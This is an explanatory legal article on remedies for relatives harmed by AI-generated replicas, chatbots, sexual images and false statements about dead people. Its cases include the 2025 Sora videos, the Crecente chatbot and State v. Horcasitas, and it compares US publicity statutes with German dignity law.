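# Legal remedies for relatives harmed by AI-generated content about the dead

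## What AI content about the dead is, and who can be harmed by it

Generative AI is software that produces video, speech, pictures and text on request, including in the likeness of someone who has died. A replica is a realistic computer-generated imitation of a specific person's face, body or voice. The people hurt by a replica of a dead person, or by false or degrading AI output about one, are usually the surviving relatives. Their legal remedies are claims to have the content removed, to stop someone making more of it, or to recover money. Most of the law they must rely on is older than the technology, and it varies widely between countries and between US states.

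### The Sora videos of October 2025

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, launched a video app called Sora 2 around the start of October 2025. The app turned a user's typed description into a realistic video that was easy to post on social media. It reached a million downloads in under five days, according to *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025).

Users immediately began making AI videos of dead celebrities. MPR News (2025) described clips of the comedian Robin Williams talking on a park bench, Michael Jackson stealing someone's chicken nuggets, and Martin Luther King Jr. changing his "I Have a Dream" speech. UATL (2025) reported cruder videos in which King stole from a grocery store, ran from the police, or used the bathroom.

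Fans of Williams were sending such videos to his daughter Zelda. About a week after the launch, she asked them on Instagram to stop and called the clips "horrible TikTok slop" (Mouriquand, 2025, *Robin Williams' daughter Zelda Williams on AI deepfakes of her father*). King's daughter, Bernice A. King, complained that users were treating her father's image in a "demeaning, disjointed" way (Fortune, 2025).

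OpenAI barred users from making videos of living public figures without their consent but let anyone depict "historical figures", as Fortune (2025) had explained a few days before the King complaint became news. In mid-October OpenAI paused videos of King and gave other estates a way to request the same. It cited "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures" but also said it believed that public figures and their families should control how others use their likeness, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr*. Both positions are respectable, but courts and legislatures have to choose between them more often than OpenAI's wording suggests.

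### What kinds of content there are

The Sora clips are replica video and voice. Because they resemble the dead person, they can hurt relatives without deceiving anyone. A clip of King robbing a grocery store can be painful to his daughter even if no one believes he did it. A law that applies only when viewers are fooled will therefore miss much of what the families objected to.

A chatbot can pose as a dead person and hold conversations. The best-documented case is that of Jennifer Ann Crecente, a high school senior in Austin, Texas, whose ex-boyfriend murdered her in 2006. On 2 October 2024 her father, Drew Crecente, woke to a Google alert about a new profile of her on Character.AI, a service where users create characters for themselves and others to chat with. The Washington Post's *His daughter was murdered. Then she reappeared as an AI chatbot* (2024) reports that the profile carried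 her full name, her yearbook photograph and a short, false biography. Loh's *A girl murdered in 2006 was just revived as an AI chatbot* adds that she was his only child and that he had never agreed to anyone using her likeness.

Jennifer's uncle, Brian Crecente, who founded the video game news site Kotaku, protested on X, and Character.AI announced the same day that it had removed the chatbot. According to NDTV, the company told reporters that it moderated the service with blocklists, among other means. This partly explains how the profile appeared, since a company can put famous names on a blocklist but can hardly list every private person who has died.

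A video is complete when it is posted, so relatives can complain about fixed content. A chatbot, however, writes new sentences for each visitor, and no one, including the person who set it up, has read all of them.

Sexual images are a third kind. On the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick and Moody have covered the dispute over "nudification", the use of AI to undress people in photographs, including the use of Elon Musk's Grok chatbot to do this to adults and children. Those cases involved living people, but the software needs only a photograph, so it can also be used on pictures of the dead.

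The last kind is false statements. A language model builds its answers from patterns in text, and it can falsely attribute a crime, a diagnosis or an affair to someone. Such an answer need not imitate a face or voice and, unlike the King clips, does its damage by being believed. The kinds overlap. For example, Jennifer Crecente's profile both imitated her and gave a false account of who she was. But legislators tend to write for one kind at a time, so whether a family has a claim often depends on how the content is classified.

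### Whose interest is it?

In a post quoted in Tangermann's *AI Doubtfire*, Zelda Williams asked people to stop "doing this to him and to me". Lawyers also need to distinguish the injury to him from the injury to her. There is a third kind of injury that she did not mention.

The first interest is the dead person's own. People care, while alive, how others will remember them and use their faces and names after they die. Zelda Williams objected to AI videos of her father partly on this ground, and *Zelda Williams says 'stop sending me AI videos of Dad'* (Smith, 2025) quotes her as saying they were "not what he'd want". Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about whether anything that happens after a death can harm the person who died. A legal system can avoid the question by creating a post-mortem personality right, which is a legal right over a person's name, image, voice or reputation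 that lasts after death and has to be enforced by someone living.

The estate's interest is mostly financial. A famous face can sell products for decades, and the person or company that controls it can charge for its use and refuse unwelcome offers. One such company, the Estate of Martin Luther King, Jr., Inc., made the request that stopped the King videos. The right holder, meaning whoever is entitled to authorise replicas of the dead person, is often a close relative but may be a company or a stranger who bought the rights. In some American states, heirs inherit this control as property.

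AI content about the dead can also harm relatives themselves, by adding to their grief, invading their privacy or sometimes damaging their standing among people who know the family. An own-injury claim is a claim for this harm, as distinct from harm to the dead person or the estate. It does not depend on the dead having any rights, but the relative has to show a wrong done to him or her, which is difficult because the person who made the content may never have thought about the family.

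In the King affair all these interests aligned, which made it an easy case, but they can conflict or differ in strength. An estate may license a replica that the dead performer's daughter cannot bear to watch, or a performer may have welcomed a replica that his children find grotesque. Jennifer Crecente's likeness had no market, so her estate's interest was close to nothing, while her father's injury was severe. The choice of which interest to protect also determines who may sue and for how long. A daughter's distress ends when she dies, but a company can hold a property right long after everyone who knew the dead person has died.

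### Why the dead cannot sue

English common law, from which American, Indian and many other legal systems descend, originally held that a personal claim dies with the person (*actio personalis moritur cum persona*). If someone was libelled or beaten and died before judgment, their claim ended. Legislatures have since reversed most of this rule. In England, the Law Reform (Miscellaneous Provisions) Act 1934 let a dead person's estate pursue their existing claims, except for defamation, which is damaging someone's reputation by making a false statement to others. American states have survival statutes, which differ in the claims they preserve.

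These reforms give little help against AI content because they preserve only claims that the person already had at death. If someone had made a degrading replica of Robin Williams in his lifetime, he could have acquired a claim, and his estate might have continued it. The Sora videos appeared eleven years after he died, when he could no longer acquire one. To provide a remedy for such content, a legal system has to create a right that begins or continues after death, or treat the relatives as the injured parties.

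In most common-law systems, defaming a dead person does not in itself give anyone a civil claim. The dead person cannot sue, and the estate has no reputation of its own to defend. Relatives cannot sue either unless the statement also reflects on them, because claimants must show that the false words were about them. A son has no claim merely because people now think badly of his father. But if someone writes falsely that a dead shopkeeper sold stolen goods, the widow who ran the shop with him may be able to sue. Rhode Island has a narrow statutory exception for defamatory obituaries and similar accounts published within three months of a death.

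There are decent reasons for the rule. Historians and journalists could hardly work if any descendant could sue them, the best witness is dead, and there is no obvious date after which such claims should end. But the rule also makes it legally safe to lie about people who have recently died, and their families suffer for it. The need to protect historical research is also a weaker reason when the author is a program. A historian who accuses a dead man of theft has sources and a reputation to lose, but a chatbot that does so may have neither, and protecting its answer does nothing for historical research. Still, a court that wanted to drop the rule for chatbots would need a principled way to keep it for biographers, which is difficult because biographers now use chatbots.

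### Users, platforms and developers

A family might bring a claim against the user, the platform or the developer. The user is the person who prompts a model and keeps or publishes the result. The platform is a service that hosts or distributes content that users put there. The developer is the company that builds a model or offers it as a product.

One company can hold two of these roles. OpenAI built the model behind Sora 2 and also ran the app in which people shared the results, so it was both developer and platform for a King clip watched inside the app. If the user then posted the clip on TikTok, OpenAI was only the developer for that copy, and TikTok was the platform. Character.AI combined the roles more closely. A user created the Crecente character, and the company acknowledged that its service had been used to do so, according to Thalen, in *AI company allowed user to generate interactive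 character*. The company was a platform because it hosted the profile, and a developer because it supplied the software that composed the character's replies. The user looks like the author if the complaint is about the false biography, but did not write anything the character told visitors.

Whether a company hosted the content or generated it can affect whether it is liable for damages. Many legal systems protect platforms from liability for what others post. Some do this through notice and takedown, under which a platform becomes liable only if it fails to remove content after a proper complaint. Others use a safe harbour, which frees a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. Legislators designed these protections for companies that carry other people's material, so they are poorly suited to a company whose own model wrote the content.

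### Four test cases

Four cases will serve to compare the laws of different countries. Two come from the events above and two are hypothetical.

1. **The performer.** Robin Williams, who died in 2014, appears in replica videos that users make with a text-to-video model and share online. His likeness is still worth money, and his daughter objects.
2. **The murder victim.** A user turns Jennifer Ann Crecente, a private person dead for eighteen years, into a chatbot. The company removes it on the day of the complaint, and her father wants to know whether he is owed anything for what has already happened.
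3. **The sexual image.** A woman who was never in public life dies in a road accident. A month later a former colleague puts a photograph from her memorial page through an image generator and posts the sexual picture that results in a local online group, where her husband and parents come across it.
4. **The false crime.** A retired bookkeeper with no criminal record dies. A neighbour asks a general-purpose chatbot about him, and the answer includes a conviction for embezzlement that never took place. The neighbour believes it and repeats it to others, and the widow hears of it.

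The fourth case is deliberately difficult. The neighbour asked an innocent question, no platform hosted anything, and the program imitated nobody. The only party left to sue is the developer, which did not know the bookkeeper existed.

### When the relatives make the replica

So far, relatives have been the ones objecting. But in *State v. Horcasitas*, which the Arizona Court of Appeals decided on 30 September 2026, a relative made a replica of the victim, and the man who had killed the victim objected to it.

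Gabriel Horcasitas shot Christopher Pelkey dead in a road-rage confrontation in 2021, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. At the sentencing in 2025, after ten people had spoken for Pelkey, his family played a video in which he appeared to address the court (OPB, *After an Arizona man was shot*, 2025). The figure explained that it was an AI version made with Pelkey's picture and voice profile, then expressed forgiveness for Horcasitas. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had written the words and said she meant them to sway the judge (Gault, *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, 2026). According to OPB, she did not forgive Horcasitas herself, but wrote what she believed her brother would have felt.

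The video did sway the judge, who told the court, "I loved that AI," and described the forgiveness as genuine. He then imposed the maximum sentence of ten and a half years, though prosecutors had asked for nine and the defence for seven, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026). Horcasitas appealed, arguing that the lifelike figure gave invented statements an authority they did not deserve. Pelkey's relatives filed their own brief in reply, according to the docket in the Arizona Court of Appeals' *State v. Horcasitas* (2026).

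The State argued that the video was reliable because Wales had been close to her brother, she sincerely believed that he would have said these things, and they matched something he had written, which another brother read out in court. These are probably the best arguments for a replica made by a relative, and the panel rejected them. It upheld the conviction, vacated the sentence and ordered a new sentencing hearing. The judges compared the video with photographs of a murdered police officer's children at his grave, which the Arizona Supreme Court had let pass in *State v. Rose*. The photographs recorded something that had happened, while the video presented thoughts that came, in the panel's words, "from the imaginings of the victim's sister".

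The judges were troubled that the video attributed its words to Pelkey himself. When a sister tells a court "my brother would have forgiven him," listeners can weigh how well she knew him and what she wants. If the brother appears to say it, they no longer hear it as her opinion. The opening notice that the figure was AI did not help, since the figure also claimed to be a true representation of Pelkey. "No disclaimer could cure that error," the panel wrote. *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) notes that the panel did not object to the genuine footage of Pelkey in the same video.

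The ruling concerns a defendant's right to a fair sentencing. It did not make Wales liable for anything, and it creates no legal risk for a family that makes such a video for a funeral. Wales thinks the press treated the judge unfairly because, she says, he spoke for half an hour and mentioned the video once. However, Bot Mutiny found several references to it in the remarks that the panel reproduced.

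Its reasoning still matters for relatives' claims, because many proposals give the next of kin power to approve or forbid replicas. That power can settle who may authorise a video of a dead man, but it cannot make the words in the video his. If his widow and his brother each produced an avatar with opposite messages, kinship would not show which was right. Wales told Gault that she is ready to read the script aloud herself at the new hearing.

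## Publicity rights that heirs inherit as property: the United States

In the United States, the right of publicity lets people control the use, mainly commercial, of their name and likeness. Some states treat this right as property that can be inherited, which is usually how a family gains control over a dead relative's face or voice. Kinship alone does not give them that control. Each state makes its own rules, and some recognize no such right for the dead.

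Treating a person's likeness as property avoids a problem in privacy law. American courts first protected names and likenesses as part of privacy, which is a personal right. Suppose a soap company prints a man's photograph on its boxes without asking. A complaint about his embarrassment ends when he dies, but if the complaint is that the company took something he could have sold, his heirs have lost a sale too.

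### Dracula's heirs

Bela Lugosi played Count Dracula for Universal Pictures under a 1930 contract and died in 1956. Universal began licensing the character to merchandisers in 1960, and Lugosi's widow and son sued for the profits in 1966. The trial judge found that the licensees were paying for Lugosi's own likeness, even though other actors had also played Dracula for Universal, and that Lugosi's right to it had passed to his family under his will.

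In *Lugosi v. Universal Pictures* (1979), a majority of the Supreme Court of California reversed that judgment. They accepted that Lugosi could have stopped others from selling his likeness while he lived, or built a business on it and left the business to his family, but he had done neither. They thought the decision to profit from one's own likeness was too personal for anyone else to make later. They also saw no clear point at which heirs would stop inheriting the right. A New York court had already rejected a claim by great-grandchildren of the composer Robert Schumann, who objected to a film about him. The California majority declined to choose a cut-off date and suggested that the legislature might.

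Chief Justice Rose Bird and two colleagues dissented. She would have let the right pass to heirs and last fifty years after death, a period she took from copyright. The legislature adopted her view in 1984 with a statute that gave heirs a fifty-year right, and it extended the term to seventy years in 1999. The statute, now section 3344.1 of the California Civil Code, also covers people who died before it was passed. Lugosi was one of them, so his heirs gained the right, which expired in August 2026.

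### What a California heir owns

AGORA's *California AB 1836* (2024), an entry in a database of AI legislation, reproduces the current text of the California law. The older part of that law requires the right holder's prior consent to use a "deceased personality's" name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on goods, or to advertise or sell something.

A deceased personality is a person whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value at death, or acquired it because of the death. The person need not have sold anything in life, so the main reason Lugosi's family lost no longer applies. The definition includes people whose death made them famous, such as the victim of a notorious crime. But it excludes nearly everyone who dies, because nobody would have paid for their likeness.

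California's right lasts seventy years after death. Film producers cast a digital replica of James Dean in 2019, 64 years after his death, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Dean lived in Los Angeles and died in September 1955, so his heirs' right in California had about six years left, but it did not yet cover appearances in films.

The right goes first to whoever receives it under the dead person's will, and a clause leaving "everything else" to someone is enough to transfer it. Without a will or an earlier sale, a spouse takes all of it if there are no children or grandchildren. Otherwise the spouse takes half and the descendants divide the rest. Parents inherit only if there is no surviving spouse, child or grandchild. Brothers and sisters never inherit under these default rules, so Stacey Wales, who made the courtroom avatar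 of her brother Christopher Pelkey, would have no say. If no eligible heir survives, the right ends.

When heirs disagree, those who hold more than half of the right may act for all. If a man leaves a widow and two children, she holds half and each child a quarter, so she needs the agreement of one child to license a replica or to sue over one. The children together hold only half, so they can do neither without her. If he leaves a widow and an only child, neither can use the right unless both agree.

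Heirs must also register their claim with California's Secretary of State. They cannot recover damages for uses that occurred before they registered, even if they first thought about publicity rights when a video went viral.

A successful claimant receives actual damages or $750, whichever is more, plus the defendant's profits from the use. To establish those profits, the claimant only has to prove gross revenue, and the defendant has to prove the costs. The court may also award punitive damages. The losing side pays the winner's legal fees, including when heirs lose.

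### Replicas in films and songs

Until 2025 these rules did little about replicas, because films, songs, books and television programmes did not count as products. A studio needed consent to put a dead actor's face on a mug, but not to put a replica of him in a film. In September 2024 California enacted AB 1836, which closed most of that gap from the start of 2025.

AB 1836 requires the right holder's consent to make or distribute a replica of such a person in a film, video, song or other expressive recording. Without it, the maker or distributor owes the right holder $10,000 or the actual damages, whichever is greater, even if they sold nothing and deceived no one. The statute defines a digital replica as a computer-generated, "highly realistic" representation that viewers or listeners can readily identify as the person, in a performance the person never gave or in a real one that someone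 has materially altered.

The exceptions are wide. They cover:

- news, public affairs and sports coverage
- comment, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody
- documentary, historical or biographical portrayals of people as themselves, even somewhat fictionalised ones, unless the maker means to pass the work off as an authentic recording and succeeds
- fleeting or incidental uses
- advertisements for any of these works

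Technology companies still opposed the bill. CCIA's *Joint Letter for CA AB 1836 Oppose* (2024), from a trade association of computer and internet firms, warned that it would probably infringe protected expression and asked for a narrower definition of a replica. The worry was reasonable, since the bill's original wording had been much odder. Right of Publicity Roadmap's *California Considers a Digital Replica Law for the Dead*, from law professor Jennifer Rothman's website, quotes an early draft that covered replicas "in any manner related to the work performed by the deceased personality while living". Under that wording, a replica of a comedian telling jokes might have needed consent, while a replica of him committing a crime might not.

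The final text has its own flaw, because the legislature left in place an older subdivision that limits liability to uses on products or in selling. Read literally, that subdivision would cancel the new rule, and some defendant will presumably argue that it does. The argument ought to fail, since courts avoid interpretations that leave a new provision with no effect, but defeating it would be expensive for a family.

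### New York, Tennessee and Indiana

New York had no publicity right for the dead until 2021. Its statute (Public.law, *N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 50-F*) resembles California's on commercial uses, but the right lasts forty years and the minimum award is $2,000. If the deceased left no will, people who together hold at least 51 per cent of the right may enforce it. Registration matters even more than in California, because New York heirs cannot bring any claim over a use that occurred before registration.

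The statute also protects only people who had their domicile, or permanent legal home, in New York. The law professor Tyler Ochoa notes in *New York's New Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law Comes Into Effect* that an uncodified clause limits it to people who died on or after 29 May 2021. Marilyn Monroe, who had her domicile in New York, therefore has no protection there. Ochoa believes the film studios accepted the law in return for this clause, which left them free to exploit stars who were already dead.

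New York's replica rule protects only performers, meaning people who regularly acted, sang, danced or played an instrument for a living. The first version covered fictional roles in scripted works and live musical performances, and applied only if the public was likely to think that the heirs had approved. A conspicuous disclaimer in the credits was a complete defence. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a broader version on 11 December 2025, and it took effect immediately, according to a summary by the law firm MSK, *New York State Legislature's Preliminary Response to AI* (2025). The rule now covers any audiovisual work or sound recording. The public no longer has to be likely to be deceived, and a disclaimer is no longer a defence, but the user must know that the likeness is a replica and that the right holder has not authorised it. An online service that displays replicas is liable only if the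 right holder notifies it and it does not remove the work as soon as is feasible.

The amendment also narrowed the protection for performers. Ochoa had noted that the original rule did not require a performer to have commercial value, and he imagined that it would protect street musicians who pass the hat. The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the civil rights law* (2025) redefines a deceased performer as a kind of deceased personality, so the commercial-value test now applies to performers too. A street musician's children may have had a claim in November 2025, but they probably no longer do.

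Senator Bottcher introduced another bill in May 2026, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the civil rights law* (2026). It would extend the term from forty years to seventy and cover people who died before 2021, whom current law excludes. The bill went to the Senate's Codes Committee.

Tennessee gives every individual, famous or not, a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness. The right passes to heirs for ten years after death, then continues until they go two years without using it commercially. The ELVIS Act of 2024 added liability for knowingly making an unauthorised voice or likeness available to the public, and for distributing tools whose main purpose is to produce unauthorised replicas.

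Presley's rights holders are relying on that Act. They sued the music generator Suno in a federal court in California in November 2026 (Henderson, 2026, *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*). They produced nearly fifty recorded examples and want damages, an injunction and the destruction of unauthorised copies, including those in datasets. Suno says that it blocks prompts naming particular artists. Because Presley died in 1977, the claim depends on his estate having continued to use his identity commercially since then.

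Indiana has the longest term of the four, a hundred years, for people whose personality, including gestures and mannerisms, has commercial value. It also has the widest geographical reach. *In NY, When You Die, You Remain Really Most Sincerely Dead*, a post by the New York law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, groups Indiana with Hawaii and Washington as states whose statutes apply to acts within their borders wherever the dead person lived. James Dean, who was born in Indiana, has protection there until 2055.

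| State | Term after death | Who qualifies | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 70 years | People whose likeness had commercial value at death or because of it | At least $750 for commercial use; at least $10,000 for a replica in an expressive work |
| New York | 40 years | The same, if they had a New York domicile and died on or after 29 May 2021; replica rule for performers only | At least $2,000 |
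| Tennessee | 10 years, then while commercial use continues | Any individual | Actual loss and profits; no general minimum |
| Indiana | 100 years | People whose personality has commercial value | At least $1,000 |

California's statute does not mention domicile, but the courts have reached much the same result as New York. In *Cairns v. Franklin Mint* (2002), a federal appeals court held that California's choice-of-law rule required applying the law of the place where the dead person had lived. The case concerned souvenirs of Diana, Princess of Wales. Britain gave her estate no publicity right, so the estate had none in California either. An heir's position depends heavily on where the dead person lived, regardless of where people make or watch a video.

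### The free-speech limit

A statute that let heirs forbid every depiction of a dead person would violate the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. Legislatures therefore write exceptions, but a defendant can raise a First Amendment defense even where no exception applies. California's courts have developed the best-known test for that defense.

California's transformative use test comes from *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001). Saderup sold prints and T-shirts of his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges, and the company that owned the dead comedians' rights sued. The Supreme Court of California asked whether the artist had added enough of his own to transform the likeness into something more than an imitation. If so, the First Amendment protects the work; otherwise, the heirs win. In a close case, judges can also ask whether the work's value comes mainly from the celebrity's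 fame. Saderup lost because his skill had gone into drawing the comedians accurately.

In *Winter v. DC Comics* (2003), the same court protected a comic book that turned two living musicians, Johnny and Edgar Winter, into half-human, half-worm villains. In *No Doubt v. Activision* (2011), an appeal court refused protection to a video game whose avatars reproduced the members of a rock band doing what they were famous for, performing songs. Replica software is built for this kind of accuracy, so heirs would seem to have the stronger argument.

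But the test is awkward for families. An affectionate clip of Robin Williams doing a stand-up routine is close to the No Doubt avatars and probably unprotected. A clip that puts Martin Luther King Jr. in a grocery-store robbery changes him a great deal, so a defendant would call it transformative, or parody. The defence tends to be stronger the more grotesque the treatment is. This makes sense if the purpose is to stop people selling substitutes for the real performer, since a drawing of a guitarist as half worm doesn't compete with his records. It makes little sense as protection for a daughter's feelings, which the test was never meant to provide.

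The other leading case is *de Havilland v. FX Networks* (2018). Olivia de Havilland, then 101 and still living, sued over *Feud*, a television drama of more than six hours in which Catherine Zeta-Jones played her for under seventeen minutes. The trial judge thought that the producers' effort to make the portrayal realistic counted against them. The appeal court disagreed and threw the case out. It held that no one owns history, and that film-makers may portray real people without permission or payment.

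The judges drew on an opinion that Chief Justice Bird had written in 1979 in a companion to the Lugosi case. There, the Supreme Court of California rejected a claim by a man who said he was Rudolph Valentino's nephew and objected to a fictionalised television film about the actor. The majority applied its rule that the right of publicity died with Valentino. Bird believed that the right should pass to heirs, but thought the nephew should lose anyway because fiction about real people is protected speech. Her two positions are compatible, since heirs may control the use of a dead person's face on merchandise without controlling fiction about that person's life.

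Digital replicas fall between an actor's portrayal of a person and the use of that person's own performances. A viewer of *Feud* knows that Zeta-Jones is acting, and the real de Havilland's performances remain her own. A film that used a replica of de Havilland would take her actual face. But a serious director might have good artistic reasons to use a replica, and it is hard to see why a biographical film should lose constitutional protection because its lead is computer-generated rather than an actor in heavy make-up. No published decision has settled this question.

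State laws differ on when a dead performer can be depicted without the heirs' consent. In *Publicity Rights Are Expanding in the Shadow of the First Amendment*, Bigman points out that New York exempts a representation of a dead performer "as themself", while California does so only in a documentary, historical or biographical setting. The park-bench video shows Williams as himself, which would probably defeat a claim in New York, even though Rothman's *New York*, a summary of the state's law on Right of Publicity Roadmap, describes the 2025 amendment as a gain for estates. In California, the user would have to persuade a court that a video of Williams chatting on a bench fits one of the exempt settings.

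### The four test cases

These statutes were written for people like the performer Robin Williams, who lived in California and whose likeness was valuable when he died. The right to his likeness lasts until August 2084. A registered right holder could claim at least $10,000 for an AI-generated clip of him made since the start of 2025, subject to the exceptions.

But his daughter, Zelda Williams, may not be that right holder. A trust document that became public in 2015 showed that Williams had left the rights in his name and likeness to a charity, the Windfall Foundation, and had barred their exploitation for twenty-five years after his death. If that arrangement still stands, the foundation decides whether to sue over the Sora videos. She can ask it to sue, but her own distress gives her no claim under the statute.

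The father of Jennifer Crecente, the murder victim, has a much weaker case. She lived in Texas, so a court that followed the domicile rule would apply Texas law. That law also depends on commercial value, but it counts value that arises after death. He could argue that Character.AI, a business, had found a commercial use for her identity. But the same argument would work for every name on the service, so the test would exclude nobody. Even in California, he would struggle to use the replica rule, because a photograph attached to a typed conversation is neither a film nor a sound recording.

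The identity of the woman in the sexual-image case had no commercial value either, and her former colleague sold nothing. AB 1836 would not help her husband even if she had been famous, because it covers audiovisual works and sound recordings, and the picture is a still. The bookkeeper's widow has the weakest claim, because a chatbot's false statement that he had a conviction does not imitate his face or voice, and an answer to a neighbour's question is not merchandise.

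Tennessee is the partial exception, because it gives unknown people a right too. If a stranger cloned a dead son's voice, his family could sue within ten years of his death, whether or not his voice had commercial value. The right is less certain for pictures, since the Act's definition of "likeness" still refers to commercial purposes. The proposed federal right would also cover people who were never famous. These laws suggest that a legislature can drop the commercial-value test and still call the right property. With no lost sales, no profits to claim and no minimum award, an obscure family in Tennessee may get an injunction and very little money.

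### Selling the dead

Critics object that these laws reward estates for using the dead commercially, which is what relatives complain about. Tennessee's rule is the clearest example. After ten years, a family that keeps a dead singer off the market loses its right, but it can hold on to it indefinitely by licensing him for advertisements. The statutes also encourage heirs to talk about the dead as property. A representative of Presley's rights holders told reporters that the singer's name, image, likeness and music were "among the most valuable intellectual property assets in the world."

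If a likeness is property, the federal government can also tax it when it passes to heirs. A family that never wanted to sell the rights to a parent's likeness could in principle have to do so to pay the tax. Michael Jackson's estate valued his likeness at $2,105, the Internal Revenue Service argued at trial for about $161 million, and in 2021 the Tax Court valued it at roughly $4.2 million.

Rothman has a more basic objection. Supporters of New York's bill justified it by the dead person's right of control. In Right of Publicity Roadmap's *New York Reintroduces Much Improved Postmortem Right of Publicity Bill*, she replied that the dead have no such right, "because they are dead!" In her view, the control passes to someone else, who may use it well or badly.

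Williams himself is probably the best answer to her. He used the property right to prevent commercial use of his likeness for a generation, and he could give that control to a charity only because the law treated it as transferable. Treating a likeness as property also simplifies the lawsuit. An heir mostly needs to show ownership and lack of consent, and does not have to prove that the defendant was cruel or that anybody was deceived or upset. The heir can then ask a judge to order the video taken down, which most families want far more than $10,000.

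That last advantage is weaker in California than it should be. In 2025 the legislature gave living people an express right to seek an injunction under their own statute, section 3344, with a default deadline of two business days for the defendant to comply with a temporary order. It made no such change for the dead. A further amendment, approved on 30 September 2026, added digital replicas to section 3344 but again left section 3344.1 unchanged, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1111* (2026). Heirs can still ask for an injunction under the courts' general powers. JD Supra's *California's Updated Right of Publicity Statute Provides Increased Protection and Expedited Relief* notes that these powers already allowed injunctions where a claimant could show irreparable harm, meaning harm that money cannot put right. An estate that has spent years licensing a dead person's likeness for money may find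 that hard to show.

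## The dignity of the dead, defended by relatives: Germany, Spain, Italy and China

In much of continental Europe and in China, relatives can object to a replica without showing that the dead person's likeness had commercial value. The law protects the dead person's own dignity, reputation or image, and close relatives enforce that protection as guardians rather than owners. They need not have inherited or registered anything, and the dead person need not have been known outside the family.

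This approach suits dead people who were not famous far better than the American statutes do. But an owner can claim the value of what someone took, while a relative acting as guardian of the dead person's dignity has usually lost nothing that a court can price. Countries disagree about whether to compensate the relative anyway.

### Germany: the actor and the novel

Gustaf Gründgens was a celebrated German actor whose career flourished under the Nazis. In 1936 his former brother-in-law Klaus Mann, writing in exile, published *Mephisto*, a novel about an actor who sells himself to the regime. Gründgens died in 1963, and his adopted son and heir sued a West German publisher that planned to issue the novel. The Hamburg appeal court banned the book, and the Federal Court of Justice upheld the ban in 1968. The publisher then complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the ban violated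 the freedom of art.

In its 1971 decision, the Constitutional Court held that the dead no longer have the general right to develop their personality, because only a living person can exercise it. But the German constitution begins by requiring the state to protect human dignity, and the court held that this duty continues after death. The six judges split evenly on whether the lower courts had given artistic freedom enough weight, and the tie left the ban in place.

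They also held that the protection weakens as memory of the dead person fades. For example, when a paperback publisher issued Mann's novel in West Germany in 1981, nobody went to court to stop it.

German judges now look for either degradation, which denies the dead person the respect due to any human being, or gross falsification of the standing that the person earned in life. Free speech cannot outweigh either, because German law does not balance human dignity against other rights. Judges have therefore set a high threshold, and a portrayal that is merely unflattering, tasteless or wrong in its details does not meet it.

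The closest case to AI replicas is about forgery. The painter Emil Nolde died in 1956, and his foundation later objected to two watercolours that carried his forged signature. In 1989, more than thirty years after his death, Germany's Federal Court of Justice let the foundation have the signatures removed. Putting a dead painter's name on pictures he never painted is quite similar to putting a dead actor's face on a performance he never gave. But most viewers of a Sora clip know it is AI-generated, whereas the buyer of a forged Nolde is deceived.

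### Pictures, for ten years

Relatives have an easier claim if the content is a picture and the death is recent. Section 22 of Germany's Kunsturhebergesetz of 1907 forbids anyone to distribute or publicly display a person's picture without consent. For ten years after the death, consent must come from the surviving spouse or registered partner and the children, or from the parents if there is no spouse, partner or child. The relatives do not have to show that the picture is degrading.

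*Deepfakes and the law* (2026), a comparative survey by the law firm DLA Piper, expects section 22 to apply to practically every deepfake, because it covers any picture in which a viewer can recognise a real person. The Federal Court of Justice had already treated a re-creation as a picture of the person imitated, in a case where an advertiser re-created a famous scene from the film *The Blue Angel* with a model posing as Marlene Dietrich.

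The statute exempts pictures from contemporary history and pictures that serve a higher interest of art, unless they harm a legitimate interest of the relatives. DLA Piper thinks these exemptions will rarely help the maker of a deepfake. That is probably right for sexual images and advertisements, but German courts protect satire generously, and a user who makes a mocking clip of a dead politician would certainly invoke that protection.

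Section 189 of the German Criminal Code also makes it a crime to disparage the memory of a dead person, punishable by up to two years in prison or a fine. Prosecutors normally need a complaint from a relative, and the courts reserve the offence for especially serious insults. Its main practical value to a family may be that the police can identify the person behind an anonymous account, which relatives and their lawyers often cannot do.

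### Why Kohl's widow received no money

German law separates the dead person's dignity from the commercial value of the name and face. The leading case again involves Marlene Dietrich, who died in 1992. Her daughter, Maria Riva, sued the producer of a musical about Dietrich's life for licensing her name and picture for merchandise, including a "Marlene" edition of a small Fiat-group car. In 1999 the Federal Court of Justice held that the commercial side of a personality right passes to the heirs, who can claim damages for unauthorised use. The judges reasoned that the right would be worth little without damages, since an advertising campaign is often over before anyone can obtain an order against it. In 2006, in a case about the actor Klaus Kinski, the court limited this commercial right to ten years after death as well.

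If nobody profits from an insult to a dead person, relatives can demand that it stop and have the content removed, but German courts award no compensation for the injury to the deceased. In 2005 a son failed to recover money from a broadcaster that had shown his dead mother's body. The Federal Court of Justice reasoned that such payments exist mainly to give the victim satisfaction, which a dead person cannot receive.

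Helmut Kohl, the chancellor who led Germany through reunification, recorded more than 600 hours of conversation in 2001 and 2002 with Heribert Schwan, the ghostwriter of his memoirs. The two fell out, and in 2014 Schwan and a co-author published a book full of Kohl's harsh remarks about other politicians. On 27 April 2017 a Cologne court awarded Kohl one million euros, a record for a violation of personality rights in Germany. He died seven weeks later, while the defendants could still appeal.

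His widow, Maike Kohl-Richter, carried on the case and lost the million euros. The Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a claim for this kind of compensation passes to heirs only if the judgment became final while the victim was alive, and the Constitutional Court refused to hear her complaint. But the Cologne appeal court banned 116 passages of the book, and the Federal Court of Justice left most of the order against the ghostwriter in place.

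Kohl was alive when the book came out and when he won his case. If his claim died with him, the family of someone who was already dead when the content appeared has no prospect of such an award. It therefore costs less to degrade a person after death than before. The court's reasoning is at least consistent, because a payment to the widow would compensate someone other than the person wronged. It would be more persuasive if German law compensated relatives generously for their own distress, but in the 2005 case the judges found that the broadcast had not violated any of the son's own rights.

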